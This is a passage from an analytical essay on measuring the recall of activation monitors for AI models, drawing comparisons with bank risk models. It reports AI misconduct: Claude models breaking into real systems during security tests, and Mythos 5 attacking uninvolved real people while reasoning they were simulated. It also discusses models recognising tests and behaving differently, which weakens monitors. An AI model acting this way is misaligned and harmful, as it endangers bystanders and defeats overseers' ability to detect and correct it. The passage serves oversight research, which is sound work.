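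Evidence from real use also has to be collected again after each replacement. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 is somewhat weaker than the one for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. Version numbers don't show how much the activations changed, and a new release may barely affect a probe or may make it useless.

### Misses that nobody labels

Even if a language model stayed in service for years, it would not produce labels the way loans do when borrowers repay or default. Suppose users have a million conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 1,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read everything it flags, so they know that 8 per cent of the flags are correct, but not that the monitor missed 20 harmful conversations.

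Suppose an update then makes the probe stale, and only 40 of the next 1,000 flagged conversations are harmful. The monitor may have missed 60 others, or users may have sent only 50 harmful requests, of which it missed 10. Reviewers can't tell which from the flags alone. They could read a random sample of the other 999,000 conversations, but if the monitor missed 60, a sample of 10,000 would probably include none of them (the average is 0.6).

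Banks also can't observe some of the outcomes their models predict. They never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and undetected money laundering looks like ordinary business. Some banks therefore investigate transactions that score just below the alarm threshold. Reviewers could check an activation monitor the same way after a small shift in its scores. But if the activations rotate, a harmful request can get any score, including one far below the threshold, where reviewers wouldn't look.

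Labels can also arrive very late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. By then the model involved, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was seven months old.

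The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to establish high recall. If incidents are independent, a scan that misses half of them would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than others, because earlier searches had already found them.

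Laboratories can make labelled attacks themselves by paying people or programming AI systems to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding weaknesses. The comparison covered attacks on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, and Anthropic considers that it met its goal of matching or exceeding the participants. With a stored collection of such attacks, the company can measure recall on the day it updates a model, whereas a bank must wait to see which borrowers default. However, the company can measure recall this way only for attacks that somebody has already thought of.

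### When the model recognises the test

Stored attacks work best when the label depends on the user's request, because a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful however the model responds. A monitor for the model's own misconduct, such as deception or sabotage, needs examples of the model misbehaving. Developers mostly get these from staged tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

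The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers expected.

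For a monitor, recognising a test is a kind of input shift. The test contains cues that real use lacks, the cues change the activations, and the monitor reads the activations. Let r₁ be the monitor's recall when the model suspects a test, r₀ its recall when the model doesn't, and p the share of harmful cases in which the model suspects one. Then

recall = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀

Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful acts when the model suspects a test (r₁ = 0.95) and 50 per cent when it doesn't (r₀ = 0.50). If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of the harmful cases in testing (p = 0.96), the monitor catches 93 per cent of them. If the model suspects a test in only 10 per cent of the harmful cases in real use, the monitor catches about 55 per cent there. If r₀ were also 0.95, the monitor would catch 95 per cent in both settings.

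So the 96 per cent figure shows that tests like these contain very little evidence about r₀. Among 200 harmful acts in such tests, only about eight would come from cases where the model hadn't considered that it might be in a test. This doesn't show that a monitor validated on the tests will fail. The figure also doesn't give p for real use, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

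Investigators with interpretability tools examined transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge scored whether the model's internal recognition of a test had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 35 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The measure also depends on tools that read activations, so part of the rise could come from the tools reading one version better than the other.

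If all the examples of misconduct come from staged tests and all the harmless examples come from ordinary users, a probe can get an excellent AUC by detecting tests rather than misconduct. It would then miss misconduct in real use and flag harmless behaviour in the next test. Developers can check for this by including harmless behaviour from the same tests.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also isn't a reliable sign that its actions have no real consequences. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations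 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A developer who left such cases out of a monitor's training data would remove some of the few real examples of misconduct available.
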